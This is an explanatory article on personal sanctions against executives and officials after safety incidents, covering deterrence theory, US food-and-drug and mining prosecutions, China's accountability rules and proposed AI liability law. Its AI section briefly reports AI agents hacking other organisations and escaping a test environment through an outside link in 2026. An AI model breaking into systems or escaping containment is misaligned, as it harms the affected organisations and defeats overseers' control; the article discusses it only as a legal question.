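# Personal sanctions on executives and officials after serious safety incidents

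## Personal sanctions and how they are supposed to deter

A personal sanction is a penalty on a named individual, not only on the organisation that employs them. Governments, regulators and employers impose personal sanctions in mining, construction, banking, aviation and public administration, most visibly after fatal accidents but sometimes for rule breaches that harmed nobody. The individual may be the worker who opened the wrong valve, the manager who set the schedule, the chief executive, or the official whose office was responsible for inspecting the site.

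Personal sanctions barely exist in artificial intelligence (AI). Tsetis (2026), an entrepreneur who has money in the AI companies Anthropic and xAI, argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that nothing yet holds the leaders of such companies personally accountable in law. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* argues instead that the laws already exist and state prosecutors could use them. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a law can apply to a chief executive who has no practical reason to fear it.

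### The range of sanctions

Seven sanctions cover most of the practice, here in rough order of severity.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | Can the company pay it for the individual? |
|---|---|---|
| Written self-criticism | A superior body, such as a Chinese Party committee | There is nothing to pay |
| Public reprimand | A superior body, a regulator or a professional body | There is nothing to pay |
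| Loss of pay | The employer, sometimes because a regulator requires it | Not under the US clawback rule; elsewhere it depends on local rules |
| Removal from the post | The employer, a superior body or, in banking, a regulator | No, though severance pay can soften the loss |
| Disqualification from an industry or type of post | A regulator or a court | No |
| Personal fine | A regulator or a court | Not in UK finance; sometimes under Delaware law |
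| Prison | A criminal court | No, though it can often pay for the defence |

The order is only rough, because a lifelong ban can be far harsher for an executive than a small fine, and authorities often combine the two. BankersOnline's *NC banker prohibited and assessed $35K penalty* reports that the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, issued a removal order against a senior officer of a North Carolina bank who had lent $105,126 to a stand-in borrower and then, without authority, released that borrower from the debt. The FDIC also barred him from the affairs of any financial institution and fined him $35,000, which was probably the lightest of the penalties.

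Written self-criticism, a formal account of one's own failings that a superior body orders as a sanction, is the least familiar of these sanctions outside China. The Chinese Communist Party's *中国共产党问责条例* (2019), its regulation on holding Party organisations and leading officials to account, sets out four levels of sanction for officials. At the lowest level, the Party seriously criticises the official, orders a written self-criticism and circulates the case within a set group. The second level is a formal admonition. The third is suspension, transfer, ordered resignation, dismissal or demotion for people unfit for their current post, and the fourth is Party discipline under a separate code. Every official whom the Party sanctions under the regulation, at any level, must write a self-criticism and deliver it at a Party meeting, and the sanction decision goes into the official's personnel file.

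The deterrent effect of a financial sanction depends largely on indemnification, in which the company or its insurer pays a penalty or legal costs on the individual's behalf. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, forbids this for its own fines. Under its *GEN 6 Insurance against financial difficulties*, a firm may neither pay a fine imposed on a present or former employee, director or partner nor insure against it, so that the person fined pays it. Insurance for the costs of defending the case remains lawful. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, imposes the same ban in the PRA Rulebook's *Insurance Against Financial Penalties*. According to the explanatory note *Section 234*, British companies in general may cover a director's legal costs and damages in claims by outsiders, but not criminal fines or regulators' penalties.

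American law gives officers more protection, at least outside banking. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a company may reimburse an officer's fines and legal fees if the officer acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful (Justia's *2023 Delaware Code*, 2023). The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) generally bars banks from covering a person's costs in a federal regulator's action that ends with that person being fined or removed from office.

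A clawback is the recovery of pay that an executive has already earned or received. Under the US rule described in *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a listed company that must correct its accounts has to recalculate its executive officers' incentive pay for the three preceding financial years and recover the excess. In a hypothetical case, an executive who received $3m when the corrected accounts justified only $1.8m would owe $1.2m. The company may not reimburse the executive for this loss. The rule applies only after an accounting error, so a mine explosion or dangerous product release, however serious, does not by itself trigger recovery.

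### Trigger, fault and reach

Every scheme has to settle what sets the sanction off, what fault the authority must show, and whom the sanction can reach.

If two mine managers skip the same gas inspection and only one mine explodes, a harm-triggered sanction, which applies only if damage has followed, punishes only that mine's manager, while a breach-triggered sanction, which applies once someone breaks the rule, punishes both. The obvious complaint against waiting for harm is that the managers made the same choice and differ only in luck. But an explosion is noticed without an inspector, whereas a skipped inspection in an intact mine may never be discovered. Some schemes require both a breach and harm. Under the Chinese Communist Party's regulation, an official must have failed in a duty, and one of a list of results must have followed, such as a major production-safety accident in that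 official's area. South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which exposes chief executives to prison after workplace deaths, has a similar structure.

Sanctions differ in how much fault they require. The clawback rule requires none. As National Law Review's *Executive Compensation Clawback Policies* points out, the company must recover the excess pay whether or not the executive did anything wrong. That is easier to accept when the executive returns only money that correct accounts would never have produced. The lowest degree of fault is negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the post would take. A reckless manager sees a serious risk and goes ahead without good reason, and one who acts with knowledge is aware of the breach or of the harm that will follow. Criminal law mostly deals with the higher degrees of fault. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains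 that a conviction generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, though there are exceptions.

Proposals are often less clear than they appear about how much fault a sanction requires. Tsetis would punish only AI executives who know that a system poses serious risks and release it anyway, who ignore or underfund their safety teams, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. Releasing a system known to be risky and hiding problems both involve knowledge, but underfunding a safety team may be only negligence, and a prosecutor would need quite different evidence to prove it. The Chinese Communist Party's regulation comes closest to a negligence standard, judging by its exemptions. The Party may spare officials who did their duty but faced something they could hardly have foreseen, and officials who clearly objected to a collective decision before it went wrong.

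A similar dispute exists about companies. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo expects that under current law, US courts will not hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without fault) if the courts see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

Investigators can usually make a case most easily against the worker nearest the accident, because that worker's actions are most directly linked to the damage. The chief executive may have approved the budget and the deadline, but not the shortcut. The Chinese regulation instead places the main responsibility on the head of the leadership team and the member directly in charge, with a lesser share on members who took part in the decision. It forbids leaders to shift blame onto subordinates, and in grave cases it holds them responsible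 even after transfer, promotion or retirement. The US clawback rule goes by rank, covering anyone who served as an executive officer in the relevant period. In AI, authorities have so far looked mostly at the company. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

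### The deterrence model

The standard theory comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Offenders need not be a special type of person. Their benefits and costs are different. In the simplest version, with everything in money, a sanction deters when

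p × S > G

where p is the probability that the sanction follows the breach, S is its cost to the individual, and G is what the individual gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chief executive stands to gain $2m by releasing a product before the required safety tests are complete, and that a sanction would cost them $20m in fines, lost pay and lost future earnings. If the probability of sanction is 2%, the expected cost is $0.4m, a fifth of the gain, and an executive who compares the two releases early. The expected cost equals the gain at a probability of 10%. At 15% it is $3m, and the executive waits.

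The calculation includes only what the executive personally gains and loses. If the company reimburses 90% of the $20m, the executive's expected cost at a 15% chance of sanction falls from $3m to $0.3m, and early release becomes profitable again. Bans on indemnification are meant to prevent this. The choice of trigger affects p, the probability of a sanction. Suppose an early release leads to a serious incident one time in ten, and investigators then trace it to the executive and secure a sanction one time in five. Multiplying these gives the 2%. If an inspector checks test records before release, p might reach 15% without any incident.

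Certainty, severity and speed can be changed separately. Certainty is p and severity is S, and for someone who cares only about expected money they are interchangeable, so a 4% chance of losing $20m is as bad as a 2% chance of losing $40m. To deter the executive at 2%, the sanction would have to be worth more than $100m, which few people could pay. But a legislature can raise a maximum penalty at almost no cost, while raising p takes inspectors, investigators and courts. In Becker's model too, the cost of enforcement rises with the probability of conviction. Anyone who took the formula literally would therefore tend to prefer rare and enormous punishments.

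The evidence on ordinary crime points the other way. Becker already noted a common view among people with judicial experience, that a change in the probability has more effect than a change in the punishment. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, goes further and concludes that what deters is the certainty of getting caught. When California threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third, their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a comparable group, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefit. Harsher federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Yet a randomised trial among people who owed court fines found that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail made them pay. So the penalty has to hurt, but adding more to an already heavy one seems to achieve little. (NIJ's *Five Things About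 Deterrence* (2016), from the research arm of the US Justice Department, gives the same ranking, but it draws on an earlier essay by Nagin and isn't independent confirmation.)

It is uncertain how far this applies to executives. They have more to lose than most defendants in these studies, so severity could matter more to them. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence* summarises a review by Simpson and colleagues that pooled ten studies and found no significant effect of punitive sanctions on offending by companies. This is limited evidence against deterrence. The ten studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they compared cases at one point in time. Nagin objects to the same design in research on street crime because, if authorities punish hardest where offending is worst, the comparison can hide a real deterrent effect. The review also covers offending by companies, so it leaves open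 how individual managers respond when they are threatened with sanctions themselves.

The speed of punishment is the least studied factor in deterrence. If the executive's $20m penalty is a fine due in five years, and the executive discounts the future at 10% a year, the fine is worth about $12.4m today. With a 15% chance of punishment, the expected cost is about $1.9m, just under the gain, so the delay alone is enough to remove the deterrent. It is unclear whether delay weakens or strengthens the deterrent effect of prison or disgrace because, as Nagin observes, a person may rationally want to get an unpleasant experience over with.

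Some of S is not set by statute. Friends and family may shun an offender, and employers may stop offering them work. Nagin thinks that these informal sanctions can be far more severe than the formal ones and that they depend more on getting caught than on the sentence. If so, a reprimand or a self-criticism could deter an ambitious manager even without a fine.

The model assumes that somebody made a choice. It barely applies to the engineer who misreads a dial, but it does apply to the manager who earlier decided to save money on training. Tsetis recalls that personal liability in the food-supplement business made him worry about hazards that weren't on any checklist. This is one founder's testimony, but it describes how supporters expect the threat to work, by making people look harder for risks as well as avoid known breaches.

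### Other aims

Deterrence is only one reason to sanction a person. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* treats incapacitation, rehabilitation and retribution as separate functions. Under retribution, a person deserves the penalty for what they did, even if nobody else hears of the case, so people who hold this view will not give it up because a study finds no fall in accidents.

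Incapacitation here means keeping an unfit person out of the post by removing or disqualifying them. It can work on someone whom no threat would have deterred, but only if that person would have failed again and the successor is better, and neither is obvious after a single accident. Punishment also cannot be relied on to reform people. Nagin and his colleagues found that prison, compared with non-custodial sanctions, had no effect on later offending or slightly increased it. The Chinese Communist Party at least lets officials who perform well return to normal appointments once the sanction period ends.

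Another aim is to obtain an account of what happened. Under the Chinese regulation, investigators write up their findings, put them to the official and record the reply before a decision is made. The official's written self-criticism comes only after the decision. Officials who cooperate and accept responsibility may receive a lighter sanction, and those who give false accounts or obstruct the inquiry may receive a heavier one. This rewards candour, and presumably also some confessions by people who privately disagree. A criminal suspect has the opposite incentive, because an honest explanation may provide the evidence for a conviction.

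There are four views on how to use these sanctions. The first is to prosecute executives, the second is to use self-criticism, demotion and removal, and the third is to have companies name the responsible managers in advance. Opponents of personal sanctions, the fourth group, would instead make the company liable and protect people from blame when they report mistakes. The four groups disagree about whether personal sanctions reduce serious accidents, whether they make people hide incidents or stop working, and who is responsible when many people contributed to a decision.

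## The case for prosecuting executives

Supporters of prosecution believe that somebody at the top usually decided to run the risk. The economist Dean Baker, writing in Common Dreams, thinks this is true of AI, because he believes the companies know their product is dangerous and push ahead for money. He wants their leaders to understand that a disaster could cost them their fortunes and put them in prison for much of the rest of their lives. He compares them to drunk drivers. Courts jail drunk drivers for making an accident far more likely, even though the drivers don't want one.

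The full argument has four premises:

1. Executives choose between speed and safety.
2. Fines on the company do not change that choice, because shareholders and insurers pay them.
3. Prison does change it, because nobody else can serve the sentence.
4. The law can pick out the executives who are at fault.

If all four premises hold, prosecutors should charge executives personally when a serious incident follows from their choices. The fourth premise depends on how companies divide up their decisions, which is a separate and hard question. Past cases provide more evidence about the first three.

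### Speed, fines and prison

Executives plainly make some choices between speed and safety. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes a lawsuit in which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access law. OpenAI has responded partly by saying that it slowed development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. This may prove a good defence, but in making it OpenAI also concedes that its leaders can slow down when they want to.

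The best objection to the case for prosecuting executives is that a chief executive seldom decides whether to skip a safety inspection. In a company with tens of thousands of employees, a supervisor skips it because the schedule is tight. Supporters of prosecution reply that senior managers set the schedule and often hear about the skipped inspections. A chief executive who hears about them and leaves the schedule alone has also made a decision. The case for prosecution therefore applies much better to executives who received a warning than to those whose company failed without one.

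Tsetis argues that penalties on companies are often such a small fraction of turnover that they become another expense. Sometimes the people who ran the company have left by the time it pays. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in 2010, Alpha Natural Resources bought the mine's owner, Massey Energy. By the time Alpha agreed to a $209m settlement with the Justice Department, covering penalties, payments to families and safety spending, Massey's chief executive had retired.

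But executives often own shares. If a company paid a $200m fine, a chief executive who owned 1% of it would lose about $2m, and a founder who owned 40% would lose about $80m. Tsetis complains that AI leaders stand to make billions from decisions that put everyone else at risk, but anyone with billions in company shares also has a lot to lose from a large enough fine. Supporters can answer that a founder can't lose more than the value of those shares, even if an AI system does more damage than the company is worth. The premise is therefore sound for salaried managers and for very large disasters, but doubtful for founders facing smaller ones. Insurers also matter less than it suggests, because policies for directors and officers commonly exclude fines and mostly pay for lawyers and settlements.

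An executive has to serve a prison sentence in person, but the same is true of an industry ban, and in UK finance the individual must also pay a personal fine. The third premise therefore supports any sanction that the company can't absorb, not only prison. Prison also has a particular weakness, because prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt against someone whose company may be paying for an excellent defence. In 2015, a Delaware court ordered Alpha to resume paying the legal fees of Massey's former chief executive after it had stopped.

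The penalty is severe but unlikely to be imposed, and the evidence on ordinary crime suggests that this deters less than a milder penalty that is more likely. Supporters can reply that the sentence need not be long. If the threat of a short time in jail made people pay their court fines, three months might be enough to deter a chief executive, but supporters would still need a way to make conviction likely.

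### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, a court can convict a manager who had the power to prevent certain offences and failed to do so. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the manager intended the offences or knew of them, which is the hardest element to prove. Tsetis was subject to this rule when he ran his company because the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also covers food supplements.

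The doctrine's main source is *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. An appeals court overturned his conviction because it thought the Act normally applied to the company, as the drug dealer, and not to the people who worked there.

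The U.S. Supreme Court restored Dotterweich's conviction. It reasoned that a company can act only through individuals, and that customers largely cannot protect themselves against bad drugs. Prosecutors had to prove that Dotterweich had a responsible share in the illegal shipment, but not that he knew he was doing wrong. His sentence was light, a fine and 60 days' probation. The justices refused to list which employees have a responsible share in an offence and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide.

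*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the doctrine to the head of a much larger company. Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found signs of rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971. When they returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but some food was contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. Under cross-examination he admitted that mostly the same people had been responsible for sanitation in both cities. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each count.

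The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had not done so. They did not have to prove that he took part in it. The Court allowed an officer to argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, but prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park had delegated the work, but that did not make him powerless, and the Philadelphia letter made it hard for him to argue that he had good reason to trust the people he had delegated it to.

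Neither man went to prison, but other defendants have. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Judge Murphy (2016) set out the facts for the appeals court in *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster*. From 2006 to 2010, tests of the hens and barns found salmonella increasingly often, but the company tested its eggs only once before July 2010. In 2010, contaminated eggs made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Inspectors then found rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters. Employees had also bribed a federal inspector to release substandard eggs.

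The DeCosters each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but accepted that they had enough authority to detect the problem and stop the sales. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

On appeal, the DeCosters argued that the Constitution does not allow prison for people who did nothing wrong themselves. Food Safety News' *8th circuit approves jail sentences for egg men in 2 1 ruling* (2016) reported that they lost two to one. Judge Murphy held that the sentences punished them for their own failures, which she called negligence, and not for their employees' failures. Jack decided which barns to test, Peter coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents, and neither claimed to have been powerless.

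The DeCosters' petition to the Supreme Court, published by the FDA Law Blog, made the main objections to the doctrine: that it criminalizes a broad range of innocent conduct, invites arbitrary enforcement, and gives no fair warning of what is forbidden. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The complaint about arbitrary enforcement has some force. According to the law firm Katten's note on the case, *DeCoster Rehearing Denied Food and Beverage Company Executives Face Risks of Prosecution*, the FDA's manual used to require that an executive knew of the violation and took part in it before the agency sought a prosecution, but the FDA later removed this requirement. A careful executive therefore depends heavily on prosecutors' restraint. The DeCosters, however, were poor examples of innocent executives, since the trial judge found that they knew their employees had bribed and deceived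 inspectors.

The doctrine also limits how harsh the sentence can be. Judge Murphy accepted conviction without knowledge partly because the penalty was relatively small, three months under a provision with a maximum of one year. She acknowledged that a severe penalty for a morally innocent act may be unconstitutional. Prosecutors can therefore avoid proving knowledge in American law if they settle for a short sentence. (South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is harsher, with a minimum prison term of one year.) Baker wants executives to fear spending much of their lives in prison, but a sentence that long would almost certainly require proof of a guilty mind.

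### Don Blankenship and Upper Big Branch

Don Blankenship was chief executive of Massey Energy when its Upper Big Branch mine exploded on 5 April 2010, killing 29 people. Federal investigators concluded that a small methane ignition had set off a much larger explosion of coal dust that Massey had allowed to build up. Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to wilfully break mine safety standards and to obstruct federal mine inspectors, but not with causing the deaths. They also charged him with deceiving regulators and investors after the explosion, when Massey claimed that it did not condone safety violations.

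In December 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of Massey Energy, of conspiring to break mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of all other charges. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The charges of deceiving regulators and investors carried up to 25 years in total. Tsetis notes that an AI executive who misstates revenue already faces personal liability, while one who releases a dangerous system does not. Mining law had a milder version of this imbalance, since the safety offence was a crime but carried a much shorter sentence than the deception charges.

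Prosecutors had far better evidence than usual. Blankenship received daily reports of safety citations at the mine. He also recorded his own telephone calls, and in one he said that an internal safety memo would be terrible to have to hand over if there were a fatal accident. Chris Blanchard, who ran the subsidiary that operated the mine, testified under an immunity agreement that Blankenship considered it cheaper to pay fines than to prevent violations. This directly supports the first two premises of the case for prosecution. But Blanchard also told the defence that he had never agreed with Blankenship to break the law.

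The judge had instructed the jury that reckless disregard of the rules could count as wilfulness, and an appeals court approved this in 2017. Even so, prosecutors won only a misdemeanour conviction with the recordings and daily reports. An executive who kept no recordings and asked for no reports would have been harder to convict, which gives executives a reason to stay ignorant. The rule in Park largely removes that reason, because an officer who could have prevented the violation is liable whether or not he knew of it.

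Supporters of prosecution should also worry that Blankenship entered prison six years after the explosion, and that three less senior Massey employees received longer sentences than he did. A former president of another subsidiary got 42 months, the security chief at Upper Big Branch got three years, and a superintendent at the mine got 21 months.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Prosecutors who wanted to charge an AI executive today would probably start with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. According to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test their hacking ability and had left the test environment with one outside link, through which the models escaped on 9 July.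 *AI Gone Rogue* suggests that a company that deliberately disables safeguards while leaving a model connected might fall under the Act's recklessness provision.

That provision covers reckless damage only if the offender accessed the computer intentionally. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), former Justice Department official Kiran Raj expects prosecutors to struggle to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that built it. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. By that standard, none of the known incidents would lead to a prosecution.

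Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. The bill has separate tests for operators, who run AI agents, and developers, who build them. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. The recklessness must presumably be the operator's, since the law doesn't treat software as having a state of mind, and Hawley has said he wants users to be liable when they deploy agents recklessly. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place if it knew or had reason to know what the agent could do.

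The words "had reason to know" set a lower standard than actual knowledge, close to negligence, and would cover a developer that avoided finding out. MeriTalk reported that the plan Hawley outlined in a newspaper article two days earlier would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of crime. A company that had tested its models for hacking ability could hardly deny knowledge under either version.

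Most of the argument at a trial would therefore be about what counts as reasonable safeguards. A court might have to decide whether a developer may test a hacking model in an environment with any outside connection. It might also have to decide how closely the developer must watch the test, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only when it reviewed old records, and two of the three affected organisations had not noticed them. Engineers disagree about such things, and without a settled standard an executive could not be sure in advance of complying with the law.

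It is less clear what would happen to individuals. Senator Murphy says that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". But developers and most operators are companies, which cannot go to prison. To imprison a chief executive, prosecutors would have to show that they took part in the failure, or persuade a court to apply something like the rule in Park. The existing hacking law allows up to five years in prison for a first offence of recklessly causing damage, if the losses reach $5,000 or the offence meets one of several other conditions. Hawley wants to raise criminal penalties.

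The bill is also at an early stage. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, described it only as announced. On 9 November 2026, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed.

### What Baker and Tsetis want

Baker would welcome sensible regulation, but he does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or prosecute its makers in the public interest, so he looks to state prosecutors and existing law. His hypothetical cases are an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, one that falsifies drug trial results, and one that destroys a bank's records. The Hawley–Murphy bill would only partly meet his concern. State attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers,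 but federal prosecutors would still bring the federal criminal charges.

State law may help him less than he expects. Dickinson Wright notes that state hacking laws, like the federal one, generally require intentional or knowing conduct. The traffic case is more promising, because state homicide laws usually cover deaths caused by recklessness. States have also shown that they will pursue an individual. Florida's attorney general has sued Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI, and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. But the suit is civil, so nobody can go to prison as a result.

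Baker's comparison with drunk driving supports a stricter rule than most of his examples do. The police can arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody, because the law defines the offence by the amount of alcohol in the driver's blood. The equivalent in AI would be a penalty for testing or releasing a model without specified safeguards, even if no harm resulted. Baker seems to want this too, since he says companies that test without appropriate safeguards should face possible criminal penalties. But no legislature has yet defined an equivalent of the blood-alcohol limit for AI, and until one does, prosecutors will mostly have to wait until a model causes damage.

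Tsetis is more cautious, and leaves open whether liability should be civil or criminal. He mainly wants personal liability to change how executives run their companies, as he says it changed how he ran his own. He says he made sure that problems reached him early, before anyone could play them down, and became willing to delay or refuse a product even when money was at stake. He argues that this change is needed more in AI than in supplements, because a supplement reaches only its buyers, while an AI failure could affect a whole city or country. His account does not show whether the threat of prison would have the same effect as the threat of a lawsuit, and frightened subordinates might also tell an executive less.

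### Slower development and unfilled safety posts

Opponents say that this kind of liability would slow American AI development. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Republican senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott both stressed the need to keep up with China. An earlier Hawley bill would have let consumers sue when AI products harmed them. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would set back American AI and the wider economy. If civil claims would have that effect, the threat of prison would presumably have a larger one.

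Hawley replied at the hearing that developers who expected to be liable would pay more attention to how they build and train their agents. Extra attention takes time, so he and his opponents agree that liability would change what companies do, but they disagree about whether the caution would be worth the delay. Tsetis counts willingness to slow down as a benefit, and the bill applies only to hacking, so it need not delay work on a medical model with no access to outside systems. The argument about China is harder to answer, because an American prosecutor has little power over a Chinese developer. Its strength depends on how long the safeguards would take, and sealing a test environment properly would probably take weeks rather than years.

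A vague criminal law can also make people too cautious. An executive who can't tell which safeguards a jury will consider reasonable may cancel a useful product to avoid a small chance of prison, because the executive would bear all of the punishment but get only part of the product's benefit. The law professor Paul Ohm, a witness at the hearing, saw a place for criminal law but recommended that Congress make AI developers strictly liable. If the company is liable and its managers are not, the managers can weigh the cost of any harm against the benefits of a release. Keith (2026) reports a similar concern in *Panel* among legal and technical experts in Washington, who warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law.

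The other fear is that good people would refuse senior safety jobs. The head of safety at an AI company reads the test results, signs the risk assessments and may be the only executive whose knowledge prosecutors can easily prove. Someone who could earn as much in a job without that legal risk might reasonably choose that job instead, and the company might then appoint someone less careful or less able.

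How far this would happen depends on what the law requires. Under the rule in Park, a head of safety who recommended delay and had no power to stop the release could argue that prevention was impossible, while the chief executive who overruled the advice could not. Candidates for head of safety would then have a reason to insist on a written record of their advice. If they also demanded a veto over releases, they would be more exposed to prosecution, even though a veto would make them most useful. Food and drug companies have found people to run them under this doctrine since 1943. That is mildly reassuring, but we don't know who turned those jobs down, and food executives have rarely faced sentences as long as Baker has in mind.

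## The case for self-criticism, demotion and removal

Prosecutors took more than five years to convict Don Blankenship, and their case covered only people who worked for Massey. After a fatal accident, Chinese authorities often sanction dozens of people, most of them without a trial. Many are officials who never worked for the company. The argument for this approach is that an official who expects a demotion after almost any serious accident will take more care than an executive who could go to prison but probably won't.

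### From the accident to the sanction

The process begins with an inquiry team. Huainan Emergency Management Bureau's *凤台安徽舜泰天成爆破工程有限公司“4·3”一般爆炸事故调查报告* (2026) describes the inquiry into a blasting accident that killed one person in Anhui province in April 2026. The city's emergency management bureau, police and trade union federation formed the team with the county government, invited the Party's discipline commission to send staff, and hired outside experts. The team worked out how the explosion happened, concluded that the blasting company had failed to control the site, and recommended what to do about the people and companies responsible. After the largest disasters, the State Council, China's cabinet, sends its own team.

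Investigators then sort people by their part in the failure. In a mine, a shift leader who orders miners to ignore a gas alarm is directly responsible. The safety manager or government inspector who should have noticed this has supervisory responsibility. The people who ran the mine or the county have leadership responsibility.

Under the Chinese Communist Party's 2019 regulation, leading officials answer to the Party and face sanctions ranging from circulated criticism and self-criticism to dismissal and Party discipline. The state news agency Xinhua stressed in *CPC issues revised regulation on Party accountability* (2019) that responsibility for serious breaches lasts for life. A mayor who approved a dangerous chemical plant could therefore still face discipline ten years later, even after two promotions.

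The head of a Party body must approve an investigation before it starts. The official under investigation can sign the investigators' statement of the facts, sign it with objections or refuse to sign. The investigators' final report describes the official's attitude as well as the evidence. Once the Party has decided on a transfer, demotion or dismissal, it has a month to complete the paperwork. Separate rules tie promotion to safety. Death ceilings set yearly limits on accidental deaths in a province, and under the one-vote veto, a single listed failure bars an official from promotion.

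### Fines and bans for company heads

State law makes the head of a company the first person responsible for safety there, according to China Justice Observer's *Work Safety Law of China*. China Daily (2021) reported that legislators increased the penalties for responsible individuals from September 2021. If the head neglects this duty and an accident follows, the fine depends on how serious the accident was. The rates below are from the text of the law in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Work Safety* (2021). The death thresholds are from a 2007 State Council regulation, under which injuries and financial losses can also put an accident in a higher class.

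| Class of accident | Deaths | Fine, as a share of the head's income in the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Up to 2 | 40% |
| Relatively serious | 3 to 9 | 60% |
| Serious | 10 to 29 | 80% |
| Extremely serious | 30 or more | 100% |

A mine's chief executive who earned 500,000 yuan last year and neglected the ventilation would be fined 300,000 yuan if six miners died. If an inspector found the same neglect before anyone was hurt, the fine would be between 20,000 and 50,000 yuan. The law therefore punishes neglect even when no one is hurt, but much more lightly. The fine also doesn't depend on how much the executive gained from the neglect, so one who made 5m yuan from it could pay even the larger fine and keep most of the money.

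An industry ban is harder to absorb. A company head who loses the post or receives a criminal punishment over an accident is barred from running any production business for five years. After a serious or extremely serious accident, the head is barred for life from running one in that industry. Other safety managers can lose their safety qualifications and 20% to 50% of a year's income.

The law also applies to state inspectors. Even if no accident has happened, a department must demote or dismiss an inspector who approves a site that fails the legal safety conditions, or who finds a dangerous hazard and does not deal with it promptly.

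Since February 2026, departments have imposed these penalties under new measures from the Ministry of Emergency Management, *安全生产违法行为行政处罚办法* (2025). The measures include small fines, of 1,000 to 20,000 yuan, for managers who order workers to take risks, exceed the approved output or hide hazards, again without any need for an accident. They also list circulated criticism among the penalties, so a company manager who has nothing to do with the Party can face a public reprimand too. (Chinese data law provides for personal fines as well.)

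### The Goutou mine

On 18 August 2024, coal and gas burst out of the rock at the Goutou Coal Mine in Yunnan, south-west China, killing six people and injuring one. Xinhua's *21 civil servants face punishment over fatal 2024 coal mine accident* (2026) reports that investigators blamed the mine for operating recklessly and illegally, the mine safety regulators for failing to do their job, and the local authorities for poor supervision.

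The investigators recommended action against 40 people. They wanted to refer ten of them, including the mine's legal representative, general manager and mine manager, to the judicial authorities, and another 21, all local civil servants, to the disciplinary bodies. The mine was fined 6m yuan and placed on an official list of seriously discredited companies.

The 40 recommendations covered more than six people for every death, and over half of those people were civil servants. Upper Big Branch killed almost five times as many miners, and American prosecutors convicted only a handful of people. But the disciplinary bodies still had to choose a sanction for each civil servant, and a self-criticism would have been much milder than dismissal.

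### Why milder sanctions might deter more

Self-criticism and demotion are milder than prison, but they can be much more likely. Evidence on ordinary crime suggests that making punishment more likely deters people more than making it harsher.

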